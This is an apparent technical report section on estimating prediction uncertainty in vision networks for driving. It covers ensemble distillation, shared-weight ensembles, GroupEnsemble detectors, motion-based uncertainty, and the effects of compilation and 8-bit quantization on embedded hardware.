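Very different predictions can have the same average, as in the earlier example of a grey shape that could be a pedestrian or a post. The table compares two such shapes for an ensemble of four networks, listing the probabilities that each shape is a pedestrian and the entropies in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits).

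| | First shape | Second shape |
|---|---|---|
| Four members | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Disagreement | 0 | 0.49 |

The disagreement is also called mutual information. A student network trained on the ensemble's average prediction learns to output 0.5 for both shapes, so it cannot distinguish the shape for which all four members predict about 0.5 from the one for which their predictions conflict.

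In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019) trained one network to match the average prediction of 100 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. This student network misclassified 6.7% of test images, compared with 6.2% for the ensemble and 8.0% for an ordinary single network, so it kept most of the ensemble's gain in accuracy. But it was worse than both at recognizing photographs of scenes such as bedrooms as unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.945 for the ensemble and 0.913 for the single network.

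### A student that predicts a distribution

Malinin and colleagues' ensemble distribution distillation gives the student a Dirichlet output like that of an evidential network, but trains the student to maximize the likelihood of the ensemble members' predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$ under that Dirichlet distribution.

$$\mathcal L=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln\mathrm{Dir}(p_m;\alpha),\qquad \alpha_k=e^{z_k}$$

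The average of this distribution is the ordinary softmax of the logits $z_k$, so the network needs no new layers. The overall size of the logits, which softmax ignores, now encodes how closely the members agree. With $\alpha_0$ for the sum of the $\alpha_k$ and $\psi$ for the digamma function (the slope of the logarithm of the gamma function), the disagreement has an exact formula:

$$\text{disagreement}=H[\bar p]-\Bigl[\psi(\alpha_0+1)-\sum_k \bar p_k\,\psi(\alpha_k+1)\Bigr],\qquad \bar p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}$$

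For the first grey shape, the loss keeps falling as both values of $\alpha$ grow, and the disagreement approaches zero. For the second, the best $\alpha$ is 0.43 for each class, which gives a disagreement of 0.33 nats, compared with the true figure of 0.49. Even a perfectly trained student would underestimate the disagreement here, because a Dirichlet distribution puts some weight on probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, which none of the four members predicted.

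Malinin and colleagues saw a related mismatch on real images, where their student was more uncertain than the ensemble about unfamiliar inputs. This did little harm to OOD detection, which depends only on ranking inputs correctly by uncertainty, but they consider it one reason the student did not fully reproduce the ensemble's calibration.

The student is hard to train at first because its distribution centers on equal probabilities, while the ensemble members put nearly all the probability on one class for training images. Malinin and colleagues found it essential to start with a higher softmax temperature for both teacher and student, which brings the two distributions closer together, and to lower it to 1 as training goes on.

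On CIFAR-100, the Dirichlet student reached an AUROC of 0.838 for the same unfamiliar scenes. The ensemble reached 0.884, a single network 0.756 and a student trained on the ensemble's average prediction 0.738. Part of the Dirichlet student's lead over the last two comes from using disagreement as the score. Its AUROC was 0.806 with the entropy of the average prediction instead.

### Trouble with many classes

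The Dirichlet loss works badly when there are many classes. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, could not get it even to begin converging on ImageNet. They traced the problem to the gradient for each logit:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial z_k}=\alpha_k\left[\psi(\alpha_k)-\psi(\alpha_0)-\frac1M\sum_{m}\ln p_{m,k}\right]$$

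The logarithm is very large and negative for classes that the members consider nearly impossible. For example, suppose an untrained student has every $\alpha_k$ equal to 1, and the members give the correct class 0.9999 and divide the remaining 0.0001 equally among the others. With 1,000 classes, the gradient is 7.5 in size for the correct class and 8.6 for each of the 999 wrong ones. The wrong classes' gradients add up to about 1,150 times the correct class's, so training concentrates on reproducing tiny, irrelevant probabilities. In the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the wrong classes' gradients add up to exactly the same size as the correct class's.

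With ten classes, the factor is still 27. The problem should be much smaller for a driving detector than for an ImageNet classifier, but it may still occur.

Ryabinin and colleagues first summarize the members as a single Dirichlet distribution, the proxy target. It has the same average $\bar p$ as the ensemble, and the members' spread determines its concentration:

$$\beta_0=\frac{K-1}{2\sum_k\bar p_k\left(\ln\bar p_k-\frac1M\sum_m\ln p_{m,k}\right)},\qquad \beta_k=\beta_0\,\bar p_k+1$$

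With two classes, $\beta_0$ is 0.6 if half the members give the first class a probability of 0.95 and the other half give it 0.05. If those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, $\beta_0$ is 24.5. The student then minimizes the KL divergence from its own distribution to the target, because in the opposite direction the unlikely classes dominate again. Adding 1 to the parameters of both distributions made the loss more stable.

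Training converged on ImageNet with this remedy. The table compares the results, in percent, of ten ResNet-50 networks and their students. The unfamiliar objects are the ones chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers, on which DDU scored 59.4.

| | One network | Ensemble | Student of the average | Dirichlet student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary images | 75.9 | 79.0 | 77.0 | 77.1 |
| Accuracy, corrupted images | 39.1 | 43.5 | 40.6 | 40.6 |
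| ECE, corrupted images | 11.3 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| AUROC, unfamiliar objects | 50.7 | 62.7 | 48.4 | 53.2 |

The student matched the ensemble's calibration on corrupted images but recovered only about a third of its accuracy gain. On unfamiliar objects, it was barely better than guessing. The proxy target scored 62.9 on these objects, slightly above the ensemble, so summarizing the members lost nothing, but the student failed to learn how the ensemble behaves on such objects.

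### A student for road scenes

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Uncertainty Estimation in Computer Vision via Uncertainty-Aware Distribution Distillation*, applied distribution distillation to segmentation and depth estimation. Their main teacher was a single network with MC dropout, sampled 50 times, instead of an ensemble. The student has the same layers without dropout and predicts a Gaussian for each logit, with mean $\mu$ and log-variance $s$. For a teacher sample with logit $y$, the loss is

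$$\tfrac12 e^{-s}(y-\mu)^2+\tfrac12 s$$

If the teacher's samples for one logit are 1, 2 and 3, the loss is smallest when the student predicts a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.67. The student also trains on the true labels, since learning from noisy samples alone sometimes lowered its accuracy. The teacher produces five new samples per image in each epoch, which avoids storing a large set.

Predicting logits avoids the logarithms of tiny probabilities. Shen and colleagues (2020) tried a Dirichlet output for an ensemble teacher, but training failed to converge even though their road scenes have only 11 classes. A Gaussian over logits gives no exact formula for the class probabilities, so they draw 50 sets of logits at run time and apply the softmax to each set without rerunning the network. The closed-form approximations used with SNGP heads could replace this sampling.

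The table shows results on the CamVid road scenes. The ranking error measures how much ranking pixels by uncertainty differs from ranking them by actual error, and zero means the rankings match.

| | Teacher, 50 samples | Student | Student of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per image | 1.6 s | 0.078 s | 0.078 s |
| Pixel accuracy | 90.6% | 90.7% | 90.3% |
| ECE | 0.0038 | 0.0022 | 0.0067 |
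| Ranking error | 0.0147 | 0.0160 | 0.0259 |

The student, Bayesian SegNet, was about 20 times faster than its teacher, with better calibration and a slightly worse ranking. At 78 ms per image, it would still be too slow for a camera that delivers a frame every 33.3 ms, so the engineer would need a faster student network.

Shen and colleagues (2020) then tested both networks on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from other cities that neither had been trained on. Both did poorly, but the student did better than the teacher on every measure. They suggest that learning from a range of predictions made the student less overconfident, but leave finding the true cause to later work.

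There are good reasons not to expect the student to outperform its teacher elsewhere. The student started from the teacher's finished weights and trained for another 80,000 steps on images with randomly altered colors, which were not used to train the teacher. Altering the colors did not improve the teacher's uncertainty on CamVid, but robustness to color could matter more in a new city with a different camera. MC dropout is also an easier teacher to outperform than an ensemble. With an ensemble of five as the teacher, the student's ranking error on CamVid rose from 0.0160 to 0.0191, probably because five predictions are too few to learn a spread from.

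Students of larger ensembles have mostly performed worse than their teachers under distribution shift. They were less accurate on corrupted ImageNet images, and they were worse at OOD detection in nearly all the tests by Malinin and colleagues. An engineer should therefore plan for a student that performs somewhat worse than its ensemble, and treat the Cityscapes result as an exception.

### When the teacher agrees with itself

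The main risk in distillation is training the student only on the labeled images used to train the ensemble. The members mostly agree on these images. If two members assign probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99 to a familiar car, their disagreement is 0.001 nats. The student then gets almost no examples of disagreement and has to extrapolate how the ensemble would behave in fog.

Malinin and colleagues showed this with points on three spiral arms, one per class. The predictions of an ensemble of 100 small networks disagreed far from the arms, as they should. The student network, trained on the same points as the ensemble, had low estimated epistemic uncertainty in some of the same regions. Its predictions matched the ensemble's behavior there only after they added a ring of distant points to its training data, with the ensemble's predictions as targets.

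The choice of these images, called the transfer data, therefore matters as much as the choice of loss. The images need no labels because the student's targets come from the teacher, so a carmaker can use unannotated recordings of fog, snow and night driving.

Reserving part of the labeled data for the student would also work, but it leaves less for the teacher. Shen and colleagues (2020) instead alter the brightness, contrast, hue and saturation of the training images by up to 20%, so that the teacher has not seen them in exactly that form. Without this step, the student's ranking error on CamVid rose from 0.0160 to 0.0219, clearly worse than the teacher's 0.0162. (These figures are for versions that also predict aleatoric uncertainty.) Any team can take this precaution, but changing the colors of a clear-day image does not reproduce the effects of fog.

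Adding images of a different kind to the transfer data helps in some cases. When Malinin and colleagues added CIFAR-10 images to the transfer data for CIFAR-100, the student's AUROC on unfamiliar scenes rose from 0.838 to 0.865, close to the ensemble's 0.884. The same addition did not help a student trained on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

Lindqvist, Olmin and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation*, trained an ensemble on a noisy curve between −3 and 3, then distilled it using unlabeled inputs between −5 and 5. The student reproduced the ensemble's growing epistemic uncertainty outside the ensemble's training range. They tested the student only between −5 and 5, so the experiment does not show how it would behave beyond the distillation range.

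Before distilling a driving network, an engineer can run the ensemble on each candidate set of recordings and measure how much its members disagree. A set with almost no disagreement will teach the student little about uncertainty, and if the members all confidently make the same mistake in fog, the student will copy it. It also makes sense to leave one condition, such as snow, out of the transfer data to test whether the student's uncertainty carries over to conditions it has never seen.

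For segmentation, Landgraf and colleagues published DUDES in 2024, a simpler variant in which the student learns to predict the ensemble's variance directly. Detection is harder to distill because the members return different sets of boxes, which the engineer has to match before the student can learn their spread. The experiments by Malinin, Ryabinin, Shen, Lindqvist and their colleagues do not include a detector.

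### Members that share weights or layers

An ensemble can also keep its members at run time if they share most of their weights or most of their computation. Three well-known designs do this in different ways:

- **BatchEnsemble** stores one weight matrix for all members, and each member scales its rows and columns by two short vectors of its own. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the members share 65,536 weights, and each adds only 512.
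- **MIMO** (multi-input, multi-output) trains one network on several different images at once, with a separate output for each. At run time it receives the same image several times and returns several predictions from one pass. The network has to be large enough to hold several nearly independent classifiers, which a small embedded network may not be.
- **Packed-Ensembles** divides each layer's channels into groups that do not exchange information, so that each group acts as a member. Four members with half the original number of channels each need $4\times(1/2)^2=1$ times the original arithmetic. Some accelerators run such grouped layers less efficiently than ordinary ones, so the running time may still rise.

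BatchEnsemble saves memory but little computation, because every member still has to process the image. Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2026) measured this in *UfM* for networks that estimate depth from single images, running on a Jetson AGX Orin. Estimating uncertainty with ten ordinary members took 1,245 MB and 1,857 mJ per image. With BatchEnsemble it took 2 MB and 1,580 mJ, but the uncertainty estimates were worse. On a computer with tens of gigabytes of memory, the memory saved is usually not worth the worse estimates.

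### GroupEnsemble: five sets of queries

*GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović et al., 2026) applies shared computation to detection transformers (DETR). In these detectors, an encoder turns the image into features, and a decoder uses a fixed number of learned queries to search them for objects. The queries exchange information among themselves through self-attention and draw on the image features through cross-attention. Each query then yields one box with a class and a score.

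GroupEnsemble builds on Group DETR, a training method that speeds up learning by using several groups of queries instead of one. Each group starts from different random values and learns to find all the objects by itself. Group DETR normally discards every group but the first after training. GroupEnsemble keeps all five groups and treats them as an ensemble. On Cityscapes, the five groups detected objects about equally well but started their search from different points in the image.

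For each image, the method works as follows:

1. Run the encoder once.
2. Pass all five groups through the decoder together. An attention mask blocks self-attention between queries $i$ and $j$ if they belong to different groups, that is, if $\lfloor i/N\rfloor\neq\lfloor j/N\rfloor$ for groups of $N$ queries. Without the mask, the groups could influence one another, and their agreement would mean less.
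3. Sort all the boxes by score. Add each box to an existing cluster if it has the same class and overlaps enough, with an intersection over union (shared area divided by combined area) above 0.7. Otherwise start a new cluster.
4. Merge each cluster into one box, with a score and a covariance matrix for its coordinates.

In practice, Yang and colleagues get the effect of the mask by processing the groups as a batch. With 300 queries per group, this takes five attention tables of 90,000 entries each instead of one with 2.25 million.

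The merged score depends on how many groups found the object. For a cluster of $n$ boxes from $G$ groups,

$$c=\frac{\min(n,G)}{G}\,\max_i c_i$$

If three of five groups find a cyclist and their highest score is 0.9, the merged score is 0.9 × 3/5 = 0.54. Scaling the highest score this way, instead of using it unchanged, reduced the detection calibration error from 13.4% to 10.4%.

The merged box is a weighted average, and the covariance measures the spread around it. The weights come from a softmax over the scores and differ only mildly. For example, a box with a score of 0.9 counts 1.8 times as much as one with 0.3. If only one group finds an object, the cluster has a single box and zero spread, so the position appears perfectly certain when the evidence is weakest. Setting a minimum variance for small clusters would prevent this.

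### How GroupEnsemble performs in clear weather and fog

Yang and colleagues trained on Cityscapes and tested on 500 ordinary images and on versions with synthetic fog that limits visibility to 150 meters. They also tested a hybrid that keeps dropout on in the decoder, so each query group runs with different units missing. Their MC dropout baseline runs five copies of one query group, also in parallel, so all three methods need only one pass.

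The main quality measure is probabilistic detection quality (PDQ), which combines detection with the quality of the class and position uncertainties. Higher values are better for PDQ and mean average precision, while lower values are better for calibration error.

| | Plain detector | GroupEnsemble | MC dropout | Hybrid | Five decoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ, clear | 9.4 | 18.8 | 18.9 | 21.4 | 19.3 |
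| PDQ, fog | 9.5 | 17.2 | 17.7 | 19.1 | 17.5 |
| Calibration error, clear | 11.8 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| Calibration error, fog | 17.1 | 14.4 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 12.1 |
| Mean average precision, clear | 37.8 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 39.2 | 38.8 |
| Mean average precision, fog | 26.1 | 26.2 | 26.4 | 26.6 | 26.4 |
| Decoder time | 10.7 ms | 18.4 ms | 18.4 ms | 18.4 ms | 53.4 ms |
| Weights | 43.2 million | 43.5 million | 43.2 million | 43.5 million | 89.3 million |

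GroupEnsemble without dropout was about as good as parallel MC dropout and slightly behind the ensemble in PDQ. Only the hybrid beat the ensemble's PDQ in both conditions, although MC dropout was also slightly ahead in fog. The hybrid uses random dropout at run time, so it can give different boxes for the same image on two runs. The large time saving comes from processing five sets of queries in parallel, which also works for MC dropout. A team whose detector already has dropout in the decoder can therefore try parallel MC dropout first, without retraining.

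The ensemble in the last column is weaker than a full one because its five members share one frozen encoder and differ only in their decoders and output layers. Sharing the encoder reduces the number of weights from 216 million to 89 million. The plain detector's PDQ is low partly because it gives no position uncertainty. A detector that predicts a variance for each coordinate would have been a fairer baseline.

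In fog, the plain detector's PDQ rose slightly although its mean average precision fell by almost a third, so PDQ is a poor guide to how much fog degrades detection. Calibration worsened for every method, and the ensemble kept the lowest calibration error. All five groups make their predictions from the same features, as happens when only the head is sampled, so if fog makes a pedestrian disappear from those features, all five will probably miss the pedestrian.

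The extra 7.7 ms would fit the illustrative car's full budget but not the 4.7 ms left when other networks need half of each frame period. The 7.7 ms is also a best case, because Yang and colleagues timed only the decoder, on an A6000 workstation GPU. Clustering up to 1,500 boxes takes additional time, and merging boxes was slow in the RetinaNet tests by Feng and colleagues. With three groups instead of five, the added time falls to 4.7 ms and the PDQ in clear weather is still 17.5. Nine groups add 15.9 ms and reach 19.7.

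### Comparing successive frames

A camera in a moving car sees most of a scene many times. Running a different ensemble member on each frame therefore gives several opinions about the same place for the price of one inference per frame. UfM\* (Uncertainty from Motion), the method of Sudhakar and colleagues, does this for depth estimation:

1. Run one network on the new frame to get a depth for every pixel. With an ensemble, the members take turns.
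2. Group neighboring pixels into regions and describe each region by a 3D Gaussian, with a center and a shape.
3. Use the camera's known movement to project the stored Gaussians from earlier frames into the new image, and match those that overlap with new ones.
4. Measure the distance in space between matched Gaussians and add it to a running average for that region.
5. Look up the average for every pixel and add it to the aleatoric variance, if the network predicts one.

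Gaussians are matched in the 2D image because those that overlap there should lie at the same depth. Matching them in 3D would pair only the predictions that already agree. The disagreement between two matched Gaussians is their squared Wasserstein distance, which equals the squared distance between their centers when they have the same shape. If the predicted distance to a wall is 4.0 meters in one frame and 4.5 meters in the next, the disagreement is 0.25 square meters.

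Sudhakar and colleagues tested the method on 100 indoor video sequences, using networks trained on a different indoor dataset. The energy and memory figures in the table cover only the uncertainty estimate.

| | Calibration error | Energy per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-member ensemble | 0.17 | 1,857 mJ | 1,245 MB |
| UfM\* with the ensemble taking turns | 0.12 | 66 mJ | 1,245 MB |
| One network with aleatoric variance | 0.24 | 10 mJ | 0.01 MB |
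| UfM\* with that one network | 0.13 | 61 mJ | 0.04 MB |

One network with UfM\* was almost as well calibrated as ten networks run in turn, so most of the benefit came from comparing views rather than from having several networks. There is therefore little reason to store an ensemble for this task. The method can also be added to a trained network without retraining, as Sudhakar and colleagues did with a pretrained depth model.

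On the Jetson AGX Orin, the comparison took about 24 ms per image on two CPU cores, and estimating uncertainty used only 2 ms of GPU time, which suits a car whose GPU is busy. But the images were only 224 × 224 pixels, and the lookup for each pixel takes most of the time. A 1280 × 384 image has about ten times as many pixels, so the engineer would have to compute uncertainty for only some of them.

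Traffic is harder for the method than a room because the method assumes that nothing in the scene moves. A car driving away at 15 meters per second covers half a meter between frames, which adds 0.25 square meters of disagreement even if every depth is correct. When a pedestrian has just stepped out from behind a van, there is no earlier view of them to compare with, so the disagreement there is zero even though this is when a warning matters most.

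Errors that are the same in every frame also go undetected. When Sudhakar and colleagues ran the indoor networks on outdoor scenes, including driving, almost all the depths were wrong, yet the uncertainty stayed far too low because the disagreement cannot exceed the range of the predictions. If a network places everything within a few meters, its predictions differ by only a meter or so, even when the true distance is fifty meters.

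In 2018, Huang and colleagues spread MC dropout samples for segmentation over successive frames, following each pixel with optical flow, an estimate of how the image moves. Shen and colleagues (2020) note that this lowered accuracy noticeably. A detector could use its object tracker similarly, comparing each new box with the position the tracker predicted. The prediction would account for steady movement, and a box that kept appearing and disappearing would count as uncertain. A newly detected object would still need an estimate from its first frame alone.

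## Moving the method onto embedded hardware

Engineers usually train a network at 32-bit precision in a framework such as PyTorch and then convert it for the car's computer. The conversion can distort the uncertainty estimate even when the predicted boxes and classes hardly change, so the converted network needs its own tests.

The first step is export, which records the network as a graph of standard operations, often in the ONNX format. A compiler such as NVIDIA's TensorRT then turns the graph into a program for a specific chip. The compiler merges neighboring layers, picks a fast routine for each operation and lowers the numerical precision where the engineer allows it.

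Uncertainty methods can fail at this stage without an error message. Export normally puts the network into evaluation mode, which switches dropout off. Ten samples from a dropout head are then identical, so their spread is zero. Compilers also delete any calculation that no declared output depends on, so an engineer who fits a density to the features has to declare those features as an output.

### A segmentation network on a Jetson

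In *Uncertainty in Real-Time Semantic Segmentation on Embedded Systems*, Goan and Fookes (2023) converted several pretrained segmentation networks this way and timed them on a Jetson AGX Xavier, the generation before Orin. They froze every layer except the last and gave each weight in that layer a Gaussian distribution.

To find the variances, they trained each network for another 5,000 steps and recorded the last layer's weights every 50 steps after the first 1,000. They then calculated each weight's variance across these 80 or so records. They left its mean at the pretrained value, which keeps the predictions close to the original network's.

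For a pixel with features $\phi_i$, the linear rule of variance propagation gives the logit of class $j$ the mean and variance

$$m_j=\sum_i w_{ij}\,\phi_i,\qquad v_j=\sigma^2+\sum_i s_{ij}\,\phi_i^2$$

where $w_{ij}$ and $s_{ij}$ are the mean and variance of each weight and $\sigma^2$ is a constant noise term. The variance takes about as much arithmetic as the last layer itself. The diagonal covariance saves memory but, unlike the full matrix of an SNGP head, cannot detect unusual combinations of features.

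A closed-form softmax replaces sampling. The exponential of a Gaussian logit has an exact mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$, and the class probability is the ratio of the means:

$$\mu_j=e^{m_j+v_j/2},\qquad \sigma_j^2=(e^{v_j}-1)\,\mu_j^2,\qquad p_j=\frac{\mu_j}{\sum_k\mu_k}$$

Like the simple softmax formula for SNGP heads, this adds half of each logit's variance to that logit, which can change the predicted class. If two classes have logits of 2 and 1 with variances of 0 and 3, the formula treats the logits as 2 and 2.5, so the predicted class changes from the first to the second. In practice the predictions changed little. On Cityscapes, the mean overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 74.3% to 74.1% for the network BiSeNetV1. The largest drop was on CamVid, from 59.5% to 57.0% for ENet.

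### What the uncertainty cost in frame rate

Goan and Fookes compiled the networks with TensorRT at half precision (16-bit floating point) and timed 1,000 forward passes. The last column shows the added time per frame, calculated from their frame rates.

| Network and dataset | Plain, frames per second | With uncertainty | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet, Cityscapes | 84.3 | 69.4 | 2.6 ms |
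| PPLiteSegT, Cityscapes | 72.5 | 65.9 | 1.4 ms |
| BiSeNetV1, Cityscapes | 68.8 | 57.4 | 2.9 ms |
| BiSeNetV2, Cityscapes | 49.5 | 57.4 | −2.8 ms |
| ENet, Cityscapes | 45.2 | 30.7 | 10.4 ms |
| BiSeNetV1, ADE20K | 62.5 | 54.2 | 2.4 ms |
| BiSeNetV1, COCO-Stuff | 72.4 | 43.3 | 9.3 ms |

The BiSeNetV2 result on Cityscapes is implausible, because the network appears faster with uncertainty estimation than without it, despite the extra computation. The frame rate reported with uncertainty, 57.359, matches BiSeNetV1's to the third decimal, so it is probably a copying error. On the other two datasets, estimating uncertainty slowed BiSeNetV2 by about 7 ms.

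For most of the Cityscapes networks, the added time would fit into the 4.7 ms that the illustrative car has left when other networks use half of each frame period. But the added time depends heavily on the task, and an engineer can't predict it from the number of classes alone. The last layer is much larger for COCO-Stuff, which has 171 classes, than for Cityscapes, which has 19. Yet BiSeNetV1 needed only 2.4 ms more on ADE20K, which has 150 classes.

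These figures are also averages. ENet with uncertainty averaged 32.6 ms per frame, just under a 33.3 ms period, so it would probably miss the deadline on slow frames.

ENet and BiSeNetV2 were the slowest of the plain networks on the Jetson, although they are known for their speed on ordinary hardware. Goan and Fookes suspect that TensorRT did less to optimize BiSeNetV2's depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately, and ENet's many interpolation steps. A team should therefore time candidate backbones on the target computer before building an uncertainty method on one.

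ENet needed a further change because TensorRT did not support its unpooling operation, which enlarges feature maps using positions stored earlier in the network. Goan and Fookes replaced it with interpolation and briefly retrained the network. Such a change alters the features, so the team has to repeat any earlier uncertainty tests.

### A formula changed to avoid overflow

The largest number that half precision can represent is 65,504. A logit of 5.5 with a variance of 0.1 is enough to cause an overflow, because computing the variance of its exponential involves $e^{2\times5.5+0.1}$, or about 66,200.

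Goan and Fookes ran into this problem when computing the variance of each class probability. The standard approximation for a ratio, with $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d^2$ for the sums of the means and variances over all classes, is

$$p_j^2\left(\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\mu_j^2}+\frac{\sigma_d^2}{\mu_d^2}\right)$$

They used $p_j\sqrt{\sigma_j^2+\sigma_d^2}$ instead because it overflows less easily, but the two expressions are not equivalent. For logits of 4, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.1, the new expression gives 24.7 for the first class, which is too large to be the variance or standard deviation of a probability. Subtracting 4 from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the result to 0.45. The output therefore depends partly on the overall size of the logits, and an engineer should treat it as a score.

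The standard approximation has a weakness too. It treats the numerator and denominator as independent, although the denominator contains the numerator. In the example it gives a standard deviation of 0.42 for the first class. Accounting for the shared term gives 0.02:

$$\text{variance}\approx p_j^2\Bigl[(1-p_j)^2 r_j+\sum_{k\ne j}p_k^2\,r_k\Bigr],\qquad r_k=e^{v_k}-1$$

This version also suits low precision better. The large exponentials appear only in the probabilities, where the program can keep each one at or below 1 by first subtracting the largest exponent from every exponent. The remaining risk is a logit variance above 11, which would make $r_k$ overflow.

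Goan and Fookes judged their uncertainty estimates only by looking at uncertainty maps for ordinary test images. Epistemic uncertainty was highest inside objects, and aleatoric uncertainty was highest at the edges. The independence assumption may partly explain the high epistemic uncertainty inside objects, because it inflates the variance most where one class has nearly all the probability. They did not measure calibration or error ranking, or test the networks under distribution shift. The study is useful evidence about speed, but it doesn't establish that the estimates are reliable.

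### What 8-bit integers do to an uncertainty estimate

Quantization to 8 bits replaces each number $x$ with one of 256 equally spaced levels:

$$q=\text{round}(x/\Delta),\qquad \hat x=q\,\Delta$$

In post-training quantization, the compiler chooses the step $\Delta$ for each layer from the range of that layer's values on a few hundred sample images. Engineers call this process calibration too, but it is unrelated to whether probabilities match frequencies, so this report calls it *range setting*.

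*Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (2025) reports that 8-bit versions of YOLO detectors, compiled with TensorRT, ran 1.5 to 3.3 times as fast but lost about 3 to 7% of mean average precision on clean images.

Rounding usually leaves the predicted class unchanged because the class depends only on which logit is largest. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) states that, for any classifier, the top class cannot change if every logit moves by less than half the gap between the top two. With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the gap is 3, so errors below 1.5 cannot change the predicted class, but they can change its probability. If quantization turns these logits into 3.5, 1.5 and 0.5, the top class's probability falls from 0.94 to 0.84.

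Other quantities are more fragile:

- **Exponentials** cover too wide a range for equal steps. If the largest is $e^{10}$, or 22,026, the step is 86 and any value below 43 rounds to zero. In an evidential head with ten classes, an object with total evidence of 40 would then have a vacuity of 1 instead of 0.2.
- **Small variances** vanish next to large ones. If the largest weight variance in a layer is 0.1, the step is 0.0004, and every variance below 0.0002 becomes zero. Even half precision can cause this. A weight with a standard deviation of 0.0001 has a variance of $10^{-8}$, which is below the smallest positive half-precision number, about $6\times10^{-8}$. Storing standard deviations instead of variances helps.
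- **Covariance products** subtract large numbers that are nearly equal. Take a covariance matrix with 100.05 on the diagonal and −99.95 off it. An input with two equal features and a length of 1 has a variance of 0.10. Rounded to 8 bits, the entries become 100.05 and −100.05, and the variance becomes exactly zero.
- **Unusual features** may lie outside the range. If the sample images produce values up to 6, the device stores a value of 12 as 6. This clipping makes unfamiliar inputs look more familiar, which defeats distance and density methods.

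Adding foggy or noisy pictures to the images used to set the quantization ranges might reduce clipping. *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* tested this mixture and found that it did not consistently improve detection, except for larger models under some kinds of noise. The mixture could help a distance-based uncertainty estimate more, so it is still worth testing for that use.

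### Which parts to keep at higher precision

The backbone does most of the arithmetic, and the uncertainty calculation usually comes at the end. It therefore makes sense to start by quantizing the backbone and converting its features once, just before the sensitive operations.

| Part | Starting precision |
|---|---|
| Backbone and most of the head | 8-bit |
| Final logits and box values | 16-bit |
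| Softmax, evidence and other exponentials | 16-bit with the largest exponent subtracted, otherwise 32-bit |
| Weight variances | 16-bit standard deviations, or 8-bit on a logarithmic scale |
| Distances, densities and covariance products | 32-bit |

Networks that propagate variances through every layer gain less from this arrangement. The engineer has to choose separate steps for the means and variances in each layer, and may have to leave much of the network at 16 bits.

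A logarithmic scale spaces its levels by equal ratios. If standard deviations run from 0.001 to 0.1 and only 4 bits are available, equal steps would be 0.0067 apart, and anything below 0.0033 would round to zero. With 16 logarithmic levels, each is 1.36 times the previous one, so the rounding error never exceeds about 18%.

In *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs*, Borras, Wu and colleagues (2025) used such a scale for a network with Gaussian weights and applied the rounding during training. At 4 bits, the network kept its accuracy and still separated ambiguous digits from pictures of clothing. However, they did not quantize the activations, and handwritten digits are much easier than road scenes.

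Results at 8 bits are encouraging on larger tasks. Borras and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues quantized a ResNet-50 with Gaussian weights to 8 bits for an Intel server processor. It ran up to 6.9 times as fast as the 32-bit version and was as accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet. The network still averages several runs with randomly drawn weights, and this averaging may hide some rounding errors that would affect a closed-form variance.

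### Refitting after quantization

Quantization can improve or worsen calibration, and it is hard to predict which. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) found that, among models that match images with text, quantization often improved calibration in those pretrained on curated data and worsened it in those pretrained on noisy web data. Post-training quantization generally made the models' original logit scaling obsolete, and training with simulated rounding was needed to maintain or improve calibration. The text encoder was the most fragile part of these models. A detector doesn't have one, so it may be affected less.

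A small change in the features can invalidate a threshold. Suppose a density method uses 256 independent Gaussian features, and its threshold flags 5% of familiar images. If quantization shifts each feature by a quarter of its standard deviation, the same threshold flags about 18% of them.

The order of refitting matters because each step depends on the previous one:

1. Run the training images through the quantized backbone and recompute the class means, covariances or SNGP precision matrix.
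2. Refit any factors that scale the variances.
3. Refit the temperature or isotonic correction on held-out images.
4. Choose the thresholds for discarding boxes and raising warnings.

Pruning, which removes weights or whole channels to save computation, calls for the same sequence. It carries an extra risk for distance and density methods. Pruning tends to remove channels that contribute little to accuracy on familiar images, but some of these may be among the few that respond to unfamiliar objects. The team should therefore compare OOD detection before and after pruning.

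### Uncertainty on microcontrollers

Microcontrollers have kilobytes of memory instead of gigabytes. They are too slow for a driving detector but can run small classifiers inside a sensor.

*QUTE* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2024) presents an ensemble designed for such chips. It attaches several small output blocks to the end of one shared backbone. During training, each block has a partner attached earlier in the network. Before every batch, the block copies its partner's weights for one layer, which encourages differences between the blocks. The partners are unnecessary after training, so the device stores only the backbone and the output blocks, and averages the blocks' predictions.

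The table shows measurements for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10. The larger chip has 2 MB of flash memory and the smaller one 256 KB. The ensemble has two members.

| | Accuracy | Larger chip | Smaller chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 83% | 344 KB, 58 ms | 188 KB, 291 ms |
| QUTE | 85% | 355 KB, 60 ms | 201 KB, 298 ms |
| Deep ensemble | 88% | 423 KB, 116 ms | does not fit |

QUTE adds less than 3% to the running time on either chip. The ensemble exceeded the smaller chip's memory by 1.9 KB, so slightly smaller members might have fitted. On ordinary images, the ensemble was more accurate and better calibrated than QUTE. On a mixture of ordinary and corrupted images, the error-ranking AUROC was 0.86 for both QUTE and the ensemble and 0.84 for the plain network, so the plain network's confidence may be enough for ranking errors alone.

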